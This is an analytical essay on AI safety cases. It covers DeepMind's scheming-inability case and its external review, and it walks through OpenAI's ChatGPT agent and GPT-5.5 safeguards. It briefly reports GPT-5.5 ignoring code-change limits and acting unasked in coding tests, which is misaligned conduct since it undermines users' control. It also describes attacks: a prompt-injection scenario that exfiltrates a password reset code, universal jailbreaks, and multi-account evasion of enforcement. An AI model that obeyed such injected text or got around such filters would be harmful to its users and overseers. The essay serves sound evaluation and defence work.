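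Their template shows how a developer could write an inability argument for hacking. The developer lists ways the model could add to cyber risk, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For example, the model might help a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer starts with the easiest routes to harm, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

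The developer then chooses exercises to stand in for the real task. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a target system. Ideally, people at each skill level attempt the exercises too, so that the developer knows what score would indicate real help for an attacker. Finally, the developer tests the model, both working alone and assisting people.

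This kind of inability argument can apply to another product if the testers gave the model tools at least as good as those it will have there. When the threat is a sophisticated attacker, the template calls for testing with the best available methods, such as giving the model a web browser and agent software and training it further on relevant data. Under the template, testers continue until extra effort brings little improvement. A model that still fails would presumably also fail in a chat app or a coding tool. The argument would not cover a product with a better tool than any the testers tried, or an attacker with better training data. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state with a private collection of software vulnerabilities.

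The bigger limitation is that inability arguments work only for models that lack the dangerous ability. Buhl and colleagues expected developers to begin with such arguments and need different ones as models became more capable. That has evidently happened in cybersecurity, since Anthropic and OpenAI would have little reason to vet customers for models that couldn't hack.

A developer with a capable model needs a control argument, which applies to a new deployment only if the same safeguards are in place there. If the furniture shop has its staff approve every refund, the shop can argue that they will catch most of the bad ones, but a rival that copies the agent without hiring the staff cannot.

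A third type of argument compares the system with a baseline. Makers of self-driving cars commonly try to show that their car is at least as safe as a human driver. The shop could try to show that its agent pays no more wrong refunds than its staff did. It would need a different comparison for each product, because the staff's record on refunds doesn't show how well they answered questions about delivery.

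Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the existing human or automated system has often never been formally certified. Evidence that an AI system is no worse than its predecessor therefore doesn't show that either is safe enough. If the shop never counted its staff's mistakes, it can't make the comparison.

### The external review of Google DeepMind's case

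In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a working knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether anyone is monitoring it. DeepMind's tests suggested that the model lacked the necessary abilities.

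For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers led by Stephen Barrett spent about four person-months examining DeepMind's argument. They praised it as unusually explicit but could not establish what it covered. DeepMind's claim concerned an "AI model", which might have meant the language model alone or might have included long-term memory, tools, guardrails and scaffolds (software that helps a model through long tasks). The difference matters because memory and tools might make a model stealthier than it was in the tests.

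DeepMind also left the setting unclear by limiting the case only to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including the people who maintain Android, Chrome and Search. The reviewers found few details about which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. DeepMind didn't define severe harm either, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

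The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's argument that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. They cited two accidents. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, costing the UK alone $2 billion or more.

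Neither accident required stealth, but the two are weaker evidence than the reviewers suggest. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and neither accident involved a saboteur. The accidents do show that a single bad change can get through ordinary checks and cause enormous damage.

The reviewers concluded that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks. They found weak support for the more important claim that the model lacked these abilities in deployment. They added that the gaps reflected the state of the field, and that they could do the review only because DeepMind had published its argument.

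Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, then examined whether another company could reuse the case. Their fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people and wants a Gemini agent to write the robots' software. The case did not transfer, partly because DeepMind had assumed its own oversight, which customers do not get when they buy the model. Barrett and colleagues therefore think DeepMind's inability case is really a control case. The harm threshold was also wrong for RobotCorp, which wanted to keep losses below $10 million, and DeepMind's case still had unresolved defeaters.

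The team playing RobotCorp could not justify using the model throughout the company. It narrowed the proposal to a coding agent for product development, added monitoring of the code and limited the safety claim to three months. Any change of model version, even from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6, would suspend the agent's right to merge code until RobotCorp had revalidated it. The team still didn't have a case for deployment, so it changed the question to whether RobotCorp should invest in more controls and evidence.

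Barrett and colleagues want developers to give customers a component safety case setting out the conditions under which its claims hold and the known ways the model can fail. Suppliers of car parts do something similar under ISO 26262. An inability case, which argues that the model isn't capable of causing harm, would suit customers best. But the team expects that such arguments will no longer work for the most capable models, and cites the stealth that OpenAI's agents showed in the Hugging Face incident of 2026. An argument that a model is too well aligned to cause harm in any setting would also carry over to every product, but the team knows of no such case. Customers therefore have to write their own control arguments, which would be difficult for a business such as a furniture shop.

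### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that writers on frontier AI have adopted the name and reputation of safety cases without much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as bird strikes are only one part of the case for its safety. In most frontier AI safety cases, the argument is roughly that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing alarming. They sketch an alternative that covers a model's development, its deployment and the period afterwards, and that could include, for instance, decisions about what weapons-related material to leave out of the training data.

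They also find the hazards poorly defined. Many authors consider only catastrophes, so it is unclear whether a model that has learned the wrong goal counts as a hazard before it can cause billions of dollars in damage.

Another criticism is that the cyber template attaches evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. That argument would have to explain why monitoring will catch an unfamiliar attack in time. Goemans and colleagues had themselves listed as a defeater the possibility that harm would outpace monitoring.

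In 2024, Buhl and colleagues had already answered part of the objection about development. They described a safety case as a living document that the developer should start while designing the model and update after release, both regularly and after events such as a new jailbreak. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this passage but consider it brief, and find little mention of the idea in other work on frontier AI.

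Lee and colleagues argue that the traditional method also has to change. Engineers can check a finished aircraft control system against the specification they wrote for it, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. Aircraft software also stays fixed after certification, but a company that builds on someone else's model may have no control over updates, the problem that would defeat the furniture shop's case. Even a change to the prompts or connected tools can alter the model's behaviour.

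A review of 112 studies proposes reusable templates that specify which changes should prompt new tests. The shop could use one to require a new trial for every model version, but it would still depend on the supplier to announce new versions.

Researchers who propose safety cases for frontier AI do not claim to have solved these problems. Buhl and colleagues advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, but want developers to start writing them now because practice will improve the methods. Goemans and colleagues warn that some claims in their template could turn out to be false. The UK's AI Security Institute supports starting well before anyone can write a full safety case, so that researchers can find out what evidence is missing. Improving the methods and finding missing evidence are good reasons to write safety cases as research, but weak reasons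 to base a release on them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raises a different concern, that writing safety cases could have "bad epistemic effects" because it puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* both discuss this concern. Feakins and colleagues agree that a safety case can become a rubber stamp, and think the solution is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

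Buhl and colleagues suggest that an outside organisation could write an opposing "risk case" for the regulator. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including the UK's Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected that method. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did something similar, setting out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They wrote three counter-cases, against DeepMind's use of its test results, its reliance on human oversight, and its decision to assess the model without also assessing the organisation around it.

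## Developer documents: the argument for an agent product

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) contains most of the parts of a safety case, though it is not laid out as one. It describes the product and its risks, makes explicit claims about the safeguards and reports tests of them. OpenAI published the card on 17 July 2025, when it released the agent. The agent combined two earlier products, deep research, which read many sources and wrote a report, and Operator, which used a web browser on a remote computer. It also had connectors to services such as Google Drive and a terminal for running code. It ran on a new model from the same family as OpenAI's o3.

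OpenAI has since withdrawn the agent and replaced it with products that can do more. The card is still useful because it gives enough numbers to check how much each safeguard contributes to the argument.

### Limits on the product

The card covers prompt injection, mistakes by the agent and harmful requests from the user. OpenAI thought prompt injection could do more damage than in its earlier products because the agent had more tools available at once. It trained the model to ignore hidden instructions, ran automated monitors to catch them and put several limits on the product.

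The agent asked for confirmation before sending an email or making a purchase. OpenAI had trained the model itself to ask, so this protection worked only if the model recognised when to ask.

OpenAI's watch mode applied once the agent was logged in to a sensitive site, such as an email or bank account, through its visual browser. From then until the task ended, the agent paused whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation.

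The terminal could send only GET requests, which ask a server for a file, and only to download images or certain datasets, such as official government data. A GET request can still leak information, because an attacker can have the agent request a web address that contains stolen text. Restricting what the terminal could download made this much harder.

OpenAI also switched off memory, ChatGPT's store of information from earlier conversations, so that a hijacked agent could not leak it. The company blocked the agent from some websites associated with harmful or illegal activity. These two limits and the terminal rules did not depend on the model's judgement, whereas confirmations did.

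OpenAI also listed watch mode as a safeguard against harmful requests. A malicious user would be willing to watch, but having to watch might still slow them down, because one person can supervise only a few tasks at a time.

### Where the new agent did worse

OpenAI compared the agent with two versions of Operator, one built on its GPT-4o model and one on o3. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 |
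|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored irrelevant or hidden instructions in the visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Did not leak data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Did not go and fetch private data in order to leak it | 67% | 58% | 75% |
| Asked for confirmation when it should have | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89% | 92% | 98% |

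The agent was the best of the three at ignoring stray instructions but worse than the o3 version of Operator on the other tests. OpenAI does not give the number of cases in each test, so chance may explain some of the smaller gaps. The prompt injection tests in the visual browser used scenarios that testers had found while attacking the product, so the agent would not fail a third of the time on ordinary web pages. These tests also measured the model without the product's monitors and limits.

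Those outer protections therefore had to make up the difference. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for the product, gives an example of the attacks they had to guard against. A user asks the agent to check their calendar and emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. While researching, the agent reads a malicious comment that tells it to find a password reset code in Gmail and send it to an attacker's website.

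Suppose the model obeys the attacker. Watch mode would keep the user at the conversation if the agent had opened Gmail in its visual browser, but by the card's description, it would not start if the agent had read the email through a connector. The terminal could not send the code out, but the browser might be able to type it into a form on the attacker's page. The model should then ask for confirmation, but the attacker has just deceived that same model, and OpenAI reported its confirmation results as evidence about mistakes, not attacks. The list of blocked sites would help only if it included the attacker's site.

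OpenAI gives no catch rate for the remaining safeguard, its automated monitors. If they stopped 90% of the attacks that fooled the model, the 33% failure rate would fall to about 3%. If they stopped half, it would still be about 17%. OpenAI said it left out details of attacks and fixes to avoid helping future attackers, which is a good reason to withhold the methods but a weaker one to withhold an overall catch rate.

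The product limits compensate better for the agent's weakness on financial tasks. The agent attempted 11% of the tasks it should have refused, compared with 2% for Operator with o3. But a user logged in to a bank would be in watch mode, and in every test the agent asked for confirmation before completing a financial transaction. A user who saw the wrong amount or recipient could stop the transaction, though a phone scam victim who had asked for the transfer would presumably approve it.

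Some of the other evidence is weak. OpenAI tested the agent on eight tasks with a high risk of accidentally sharing private data, and it passed all of them. An agent that failed 30% of the time would pass eight tests in a row about 6% of the time, so the result rules out only a high failure rate.

### The biological-risk argument

For cybersecurity, OpenAI made an inability argument. The agent could not complete either of two simulated break-ins, even when testers gave it a rough plan, and it did about as well as o3 on hacking puzzles. OpenAI concluded that the agent was below the High threshold in its safety framework.

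The company did not make that argument for biology, where it treated the launch as High as a precaution. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe harm. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but its previous models were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could add up to crossing it.

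Part of the increase in capability came from the product's tools. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a helpful-only version, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. This version performed roughly like o3 except on tasks that involved finding and combining several sources. On ten very hard questions that relied on searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

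SecureBio also saw that a product's settings can distort a capability test. Partway through testing, the agent apparently changed and began answering after a single short step of reasoning instead of a long series of searches and calculations. Its scores on the questions SecureBio was testing at the time fell below o3's. Testing the agent only in that state would have underestimated its capabilities.

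Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with the helpful-only version. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from other fields. They were less worried about complete beginners, who would still need laboratory skills, and they noted that the model's errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

To decide what to protect against, OpenAI worked with outside specialists on a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and how. It covered novices as well as experts who might use the agent to work faster. The specialists mapped the stages by which someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. They marked a step as critical if failing at it would stop or badly delay the attacker, if it was shared by several kinds of attacker, and if AI could help substantially with it. They concluded that an attacker would have to question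 the model persistently for weeks or months.

OpenAI then made three claims about its safeguards. The robustness claim is that users cannot cause severe harm by the routes in the threat model. The enforcement claim is that if the model gives dangerous help and the filters miss it, OpenAI will detect this and respond before severe harm results. The access control claim is that security measures further reduce the risk of someone stealing the helpful-only version.

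The first two claims depend on the same list of categories. Help that has almost no legitimate use, such as help with evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders, counts as weaponisation. Detailed help with designing, growing or spreading a self-replicating biological agent counts as high-risk dual use, because vaccine researchers may need it too. General explanations count as low-risk. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponisation requests and to avoid giving detailed, practical help with high-risk dual-use requests.

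Two filters then check all the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. A fast classifier decides whether the content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model determines which category it belongs to and whether the user may see it.

### How much would get through

OpenAI tested each layer separately. The trained model's rate of safe responses depended heavily on who wrote the prompts. It was 87.9% on a challenging set of prompts that experts with relevant PhDs had written to extract dangerous information, 96.9% on a filtered set of risky prompts resembling real traffic, and about 99% or higher on a standard set of known jailbreaks.

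The key measure for the filters is recall, the share of dangerous content that a filter catches. The topic classifier had a recall of 0.960 for biology, and the reasoning model 0.838 for dangerous content within biology. The reasoning model checks only what the classifier sends it, so the filters stop dangerous content only if both catch it, which happens 0.960 × 0.838 = 80.4% of the time if the errors are independent.

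Take 1,000 of the experts' hard prompts. The model alone would give unsafe answers to about 121. The classifier would miss 5 of those and send 116 to the reasoning model, which would stop 97 and let 19 through. In total, 24 unsafe answers would reach the user, or about 2.4%:

0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024

Using the set that resembles real traffic, the same sum gives about 0.6%.

Neither figure is a true estimate, because the three rates come from different tests. OpenAI measured the topic classifier on examples resembling ordinary traffic, where biology is easy to recognise. An attacker would try to disguise the topic, so the real miss rate could be higher. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on harder examples, including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version, so its recall on typical attacks may be higher than 0.838. The calculation also ignores that the filters can catch a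 request at several stages.

The biggest problem with the argument is its assumption that the safeguards are independent. OpenAI used the same list of categories to train the model, build the filters and identify accounts for human review. If the list puts a dangerous technique in the wrong category, all of these safeguards could miss it. OpenAI acknowledged that experts disagree about some boundaries, but argued that its policy errs on the side of refusing too much.

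An attacker can also search for wording that gets past all the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing on o3 and earlier versions of the safeguards. Testers could reproduce the attacks in early versions of the agent. For a user who has such an attack, the success rate may be far above 2.4%. The institute had help that ordinary attackers would not have, including the filter's private reasoning and OpenAI's policy text. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would share the updated system for further testing.

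Sixteen red teamers, testers who try to defeat a system's protections, made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk limits. OpenAI fixed the causes or decided after review that the content was permissible. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on the agent and found three weaknesses, each of which let testers past some of the safeguard layers. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, and that this monitoring could be a single point of failure. It still found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

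### What account enforcement has to do

The 2.4% figure shows why enforcement matters. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker making 100 different attempts would have a 91% chance of at least one success. The first success would take about 42 attempts on average, leaving about 41 failures for OpenAI to notice. Usage limits slow this down a little. According to the OpenAI help page, a subscriber on the Plus plan could start 40 agent tasks a month and one on the Pro plan 400.

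One unsafe answer isn't enough to build a weapon, and OpenAI assumes in its threat model that an attacker needs help for weeks or months. Enforcement can therefore miss the first dangerous answer, as long as it identifies the attacker during that time and keeps them out.

OpenAI tested this by sending two days of red-team traffic through its review process. Every active tester was flagged for human review, and staff banned them all. This is good evidence that OpenAI could catch people who repeatedly sent hostile requests, but weaker evidence that it could catch an attacker who spreads requests across several accounts, or who has a universal jailbreak and makes few failed attempts. OpenAI said it had measures against people returning under new accounts but did not report how well they worked.

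The assumption that an attacker would need weeks or months may also become less reliable as agents improve. SecureBio's virologists found that they could combine background questions, experimental design and practical help into one request more effectively than with earlier models. If an attacker needs fewer conversations, reviewers have fewer chances to notice the misuse and less time to act.

OpenAI's test of novices has a related limitation. Contractors with scientific backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on producing biological threats, one with the agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. With the agent, their average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one topic and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. The study could detect only a large effect, and the results suggest that there wasn't one, though a smaller effect remains possible. OpenAI cites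 this test as evidence that users could not gradually assemble dangerous knowledge across many sessions, but a one-hour quiz is weak evidence of what a determined person could learn over months.

OpenAI says least about its access control claim. In one short section, it lists general measures, such as restricting who can reach the model's parameters and watching for attempts to copy them, but reports no tests. The company accepted that people might find new universal jailbreaks after release. It considered the remaining risk sufficiently low because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, users might be banned, and its bug bounty and repair team could respond to any that became public. This reasoning is weaker for jailbreaks that attackers keep secret than for those that people report or publish.

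### Outside reviews

*ChatGPT Agent*, a review by AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, noted that OpenAI had for the first time relied on safeguards to argue that a system was safe. It had previously argued that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. The reviewer doubted that the change had come soon enough, because the earlier o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities and OpenAI had never explained why that did not amount to meaningful help.

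The reviewer thought the weakest assumption was that users could not keep jailbreaking the system, and expected banned users to open other accounts. The red-team results were also hard to interpret, because OpenAI had fixed what the testers found and nobody outside the company knew how difficult it would be to find more. The reviewer called the security section vacuous and pointed out that OpenAI said nothing about misalignment, the risk that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Even so, the reviewer rated the work as similar in quality to Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and better than any other AI company's.

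The biosecurity specialist Nikki Teran was more favourable in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Teran, a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof of danger and for focusing on detecting prolonged misuse. But Teran asked how well the system would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop an attacker, the points on which the card has the least evidence.

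The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of agent products, records what the developer disclosed about each topic. It lists the system card, internal safety tests, outside testing by SecureBio and a bug bounty. It reports no known incidents and describes compliance with existing standards as unclear. It also lists GPT-5.1 and other GPT-5 models as available, all newer than the model in the card. If the agent was running on one of those, a buyer who consulted the card would have been reading about a different model, the same problem that undermined the furniture shop's safety case.

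### What happened to the product

ChatGPT Agent had four million weekly paying users at launch, about 11% of ChatGPT's subscribers, but fell below one million within months. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, citing figures from the news site The Information, says that many people did not know what the agent was for, and that slowness, unreliability and security problems also contributed to the decline.

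On 9 July 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, which can spend hours on a project and use a customer's files and apps (OpenAI, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). On the old agent's help page, OpenAI now tells people to use Work instead. OpenAI also retired the Atlas browser, which was due to stop working on 9 August (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*).

The most important change for safety is in how users supervise the agent. In 2025, watch mode paused the agent on sensitive sites if the user left. Since 25 August 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to sign Work in to some websites, and OpenAI invites them to "step away while it keeps working". According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a task can continue after the user closes the computer.

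Other protections have replaced part of watch mode. The browser asks permission before it visits a new site, unless the user changes that setting, and it still asks for confirmation before payments and bookings. A second model checks sign-in requests for signs of phishing before users type their passwords into a form that the main model cannot see. A feature called Auto-review uses OpenAI's most advanced models to examine important actions in connected tools before they happen.

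OpenAI went further on 29 September with "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. A dot has memory, which OpenAI had disabled in ChatGPT agent to reduce the damage from prompt injection. The 2025 card had said that OpenAI might revisit watch mode, the terminal limits and the decision on memory, so these changes do not break a promise. But each change widens the conditions in which the agents operate, so the 2025 evidence does not show that the new products are safe. The help page for the cloud browser says that OpenAI tests for prompt injection and unintended actions, but gives no results.

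### Moving protection outside the model

A protection outside the main model can be a second AI model that checks the main model's work or a fixed rule in ordinary software. An attacker has to fool both models, but the second model can still make mistakes. A fixed rule avoids that problem, although it may be too crude to tell a harmful action from a useful one.

In November 2026, Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* explained the design of its Gemini agent through the example of a user with a surprisingly high electricity bill. The agent works in an isolated virtual computer, where it opens the utility's website and the user's old bills. Classifiers scan emails, files and web pages for hidden instructions before the main model reads them, and further checks look for signs of prompt injection as it reads. Because no detector catches every attack, Google also added fixed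 rules that restrict which web addresses the agent can open or send information to.

Next, the agent writes code to compare the bills. A component called Policy Guardian inspects each command before it runs. Routine commands pass quickly through fixed rules, and a second AI model judges doubtful ones against the user's request and the agent's earlier steps. It can block a command, ask the user or tell the agent to try a safer approach. Another component, Action Safety Agent, compares each important action on a website or in a connected app with the user's request and the agent's earlier steps. It pauses for confirmation if the action would have a significant effect, even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for that site.

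Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October 2026. It is an agent that checks a user's accounts every few hours and works while they are away. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* describes an approval card that shows the proposed action, its destination and its content. The card and a separate automated check are outside the model, so text the agent reads on a web page cannot approve anything. Duet may not trade securities or move money between bank accounts, even if the user agrees.

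| | ChatGPT agent (2025) | Gemini agent (2026) | Claude Duet (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The model was trained to ask | A separate agent checks important actions and asks | An approval card and a separate check outside the model |
| Data leaving the system | Terminal limits and monitors | Fixed rules on web addresses, plus classifiers | A classifier on outgoing messages and uploads |
| Passwords | The user takes over the browser | The user takes over the browser or uses a password manager | The user types them into a form that bypasses the model |
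| Published evidence | Success rates for the model and biology filters, none for the injection monitors | Descriptions of tests, without success rates | Descriptions of tests, without success rates |

In the restaurant example, the deceived model had to decide whether to ask for approval. Taking that decision away from the model solves part of the problem, but users may still approve requests without thinking. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. A high approval rate would be reasonable if most requests were harmless, but the decline in attention is worrying because an attack may come after dozens of harmless requests.

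Anthropic responds by having Duet ask for approval less often. According to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent*, a classifier also used in Claude Code approves Duet's other actions, so users depend on it for everything the card does not cover. They also see less of the agent's work than people who watched ChatGPT agent did, because they cannot yet view Duet's browser, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?*

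Both designs look stronger against a hijacked model than the 2025 agent's, but their makers have published less that outsiders can check. Google says its security staff hid instructions in documents, emails and web pages to see whether Gemini would leak data or bypass confirmations, and that it turned their findings into automated tests. It does not say how often the attacks worked. Anthropic tested Duet with injected instructions and with situations that could lead it to exceed its authority, and an outside firm examined the service with access to its source code. Help Net Security reports no success rates from the tests or the outside review.

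Google wrote its post for users, so it would be unfair to expect everything that a system card contains. The missing numbers matter more for classifiers than for fixed rules. An outside tester could check a rule that blocks unknown web addresses by trying to break it, but a classifier always misses something, and Anthropic accepts that Duet's checks may overlook sensitive information during the preview. Without a miss rate, a customer deciding whether to connect a company mailbox cannot tell how often that will happen.

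## Developer documents: one model offered in several ways

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, but not yet through the API. It said it was still working with partners and customers on the safety and security requirements for serving the model there at scale. The next day, it released the model through the API and updated the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) to describe the additional safeguards.

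OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity, and for biology and chemistry, under its safety framework. The rating applies however people reach the model, so the API also needed safeguards strong enough for a High model. Those safeguards were harder to arrange in the API than in OpenAI's own products.

### Why an API is different

OpenAI usually has an account for the person typing in ChatGPT. On the API, the account belongs to a business, and the people typing are that business's customers. If a visitor to the furniture shop's website tries to get the chat agent to write malware, the request reaches OpenAI from the shop's account, among thousands of questions about delivery dates.

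API customers also write their own instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to follow a confirmation policy, which specifies when an agent must ask the user before acting. API developers can customise this policy, and one who wants an agent to work overnight might ask for very few confirmations. The model is also trained to follow OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions, which should limit the damage a careless developer can do.

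Some customers have zero data retention, so OpenAI keeps no content from their requests. A hospital or a law firm may have good reasons to want this. But if OpenAI later suspects that somebody used the service to prepare an attack, it has no conversations to review.

Software can call the API automatically. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI charged half price for requests sent in batches, and the API accepted up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, compared with 400,000 in Codex. These features help a company process a backlog of invoices, but they would also help an attacker try thousands of variations on an attack.

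### What OpenAI added

The first safeguard outside the model is a conversation monitor with the same two-stage design as the biology filters on ChatGPT agent. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI extended it to also block ordinary users from getting help with using agents to search for software vulnerabilities on a large scale, or with combining several exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) into one attack. OpenAI chose these two uses after its capability tests suggested that the model would help attackers most with them.

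If an account triggers the monitors often enough, OpenAI may review it automatically or by hand. It can then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI's ban on malicious hacking covers every product, but its thresholds for acting vary by product surface. Keeping the thresholds unpublished makes sense because attackers could otherwise stay just below them, but it prevents outsiders from telling which surface has the stricter enforcement.

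Enforcement is hard to target at individual users on the API, so OpenAI lets customers attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that stands for one of their users. For example, suppose a tutoring service has 10,000 students who each send 50 requests a month, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000. OpenAI would receive about 500 false alarms a month from the service. If an attacker posing as a student sent 100 flagged requests, the total would rise to about 600, which might look like ordinary variation. With identifiers, OpenAI would see that one student had 100 flags while the average student had 0.05.

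The attacker could respond by opening 100 student accounts and sending one flagged request from each. About 490 genuine students would have at least one flag by chance, so the attacker's 100 accounts would be hard to pick out. Whether an attacker can open that many accounts depends on the tutoring service's sign-up checks, which OpenAI doesn't control. OpenAI also recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. For products that people can try without logging in, it suggests sending a session ID, and a user could presumably get a new one by starting a new session.

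Customers have a strong reason to send identifiers. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for API customers that now covers its newer security models, a customer that doesn't send them can lose access for its whole organisation if suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the customer sends them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The restriction lasts seven days unless the customer successfully appeals. Without identifiers, one hostile visitor could leave the furniture shop without its chat agent for a week.

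OpenAI also has a milder response for some API traffic. If it suspects a user, it can run extra checks before releasing an answer that would normally appear word by word, so a user who has done nothing wrong just waits a little longer.

### Keeping records of misuse

The April system card describes special arrangements for API customers that handle a lot of security work or provide coding tools. Some of these customers let OpenAI keep content that its classifiers flag as a severe cybersecurity risk, for its staff to investigate. Others share information about threats with OpenAI instead. Most customers, who do little security work, kept their existing terms.

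When a customer has zero data retention, OpenAI compensates by checking each request for signs of hacking and returning an error if one looks suspicious, sometimes partway through an answer. It can also restrict the user or organisation after repeated warnings from its systems. But checking single requests is much less effective than reviewing past conversations when an attacker splits a harmful project into parts.

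In June, Anthropic required Claude Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI continued to offer zero data retention with its GPT-6 Astra model in September, though only to eligible API customers whose requests it approves. Anthropic's rule lets it investigate misuse by any customer, but excludes businesses that cannot allow a supplier to keep their data. OpenAI can serve those businesses, but relies more heavily on filters catching misuse the first time.

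### Trusted access

Stricter filters also block people who protect computer systems, because testing a defence often means attacking it. OpenAI warned that some users might find the filters on GPT-5.5 annoying until it had tuned them. Its cybersecurity advisers said much authorised research should remain available to everyone, provided that people work on open-source systems, laboratory systems or systems they own, and the model produces only defensive material, such as tests of a fix.

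For more sensitive work, OpenAI offers Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives approved users a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI started the programme with GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, and expanded it for GPT-5.5, beginning with the Codex product. The less restricted version of GPT-5.5 was therefore at first available to approved researchers in a product that OpenAI designed.

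The programme's terms addressed the problem of unknown users by barring approved companies from extending their access to outside customers or to products those customers use. A security firm could use the less restricted GPT-5.5 to examine its own systems but could not sell a scanning service built on the model. Later terms for the programme, which OpenAI now calls Daybreak, also prohibit reselling access or embedding it in a product for others.

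Each approval also covers only a particular person or service, one workspace or API project, one model and one product surface. A researcher approved to use a model in Codex is not automatically approved to use it through the API. In safety-case terms, OpenAI approves an operating envelope as well as a user. However, the approval does not limit the tools that a customer connects to the model. OpenAI tells API customers to set those limits themselves by checking each proposed action against the agreed work, keeping logs and blocking actions if the reviewing system is unavailable.

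### Tests of the argument

Most of the results in the GPT-5.5 card describe the model without these outer safeguards. To estimate how it would behave in ordinary use, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply in anonymised ChatGPT conversations with the previous model. For coding, it replayed its own employees' sessions with simulated tools. The simulation was realistic enough that another model did little better than chance at telling the real session from the simulated one.

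In the coding sessions, GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 in several ways, such as ignoring limits on which code it could change or acting when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of the misbehavior was minor. OpenAI wrote that the results were more useful for judging risk inside the company than as a direct measure of safety for outside users, who use the model differently. By the same reasoning, the ChatGPT estimates are weak evidence about API use, and the card gives no matching estimate for API traffic.

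The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran the most direct test of the outer safeguards. Its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden material for every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer sessions where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not confirm that the final version worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

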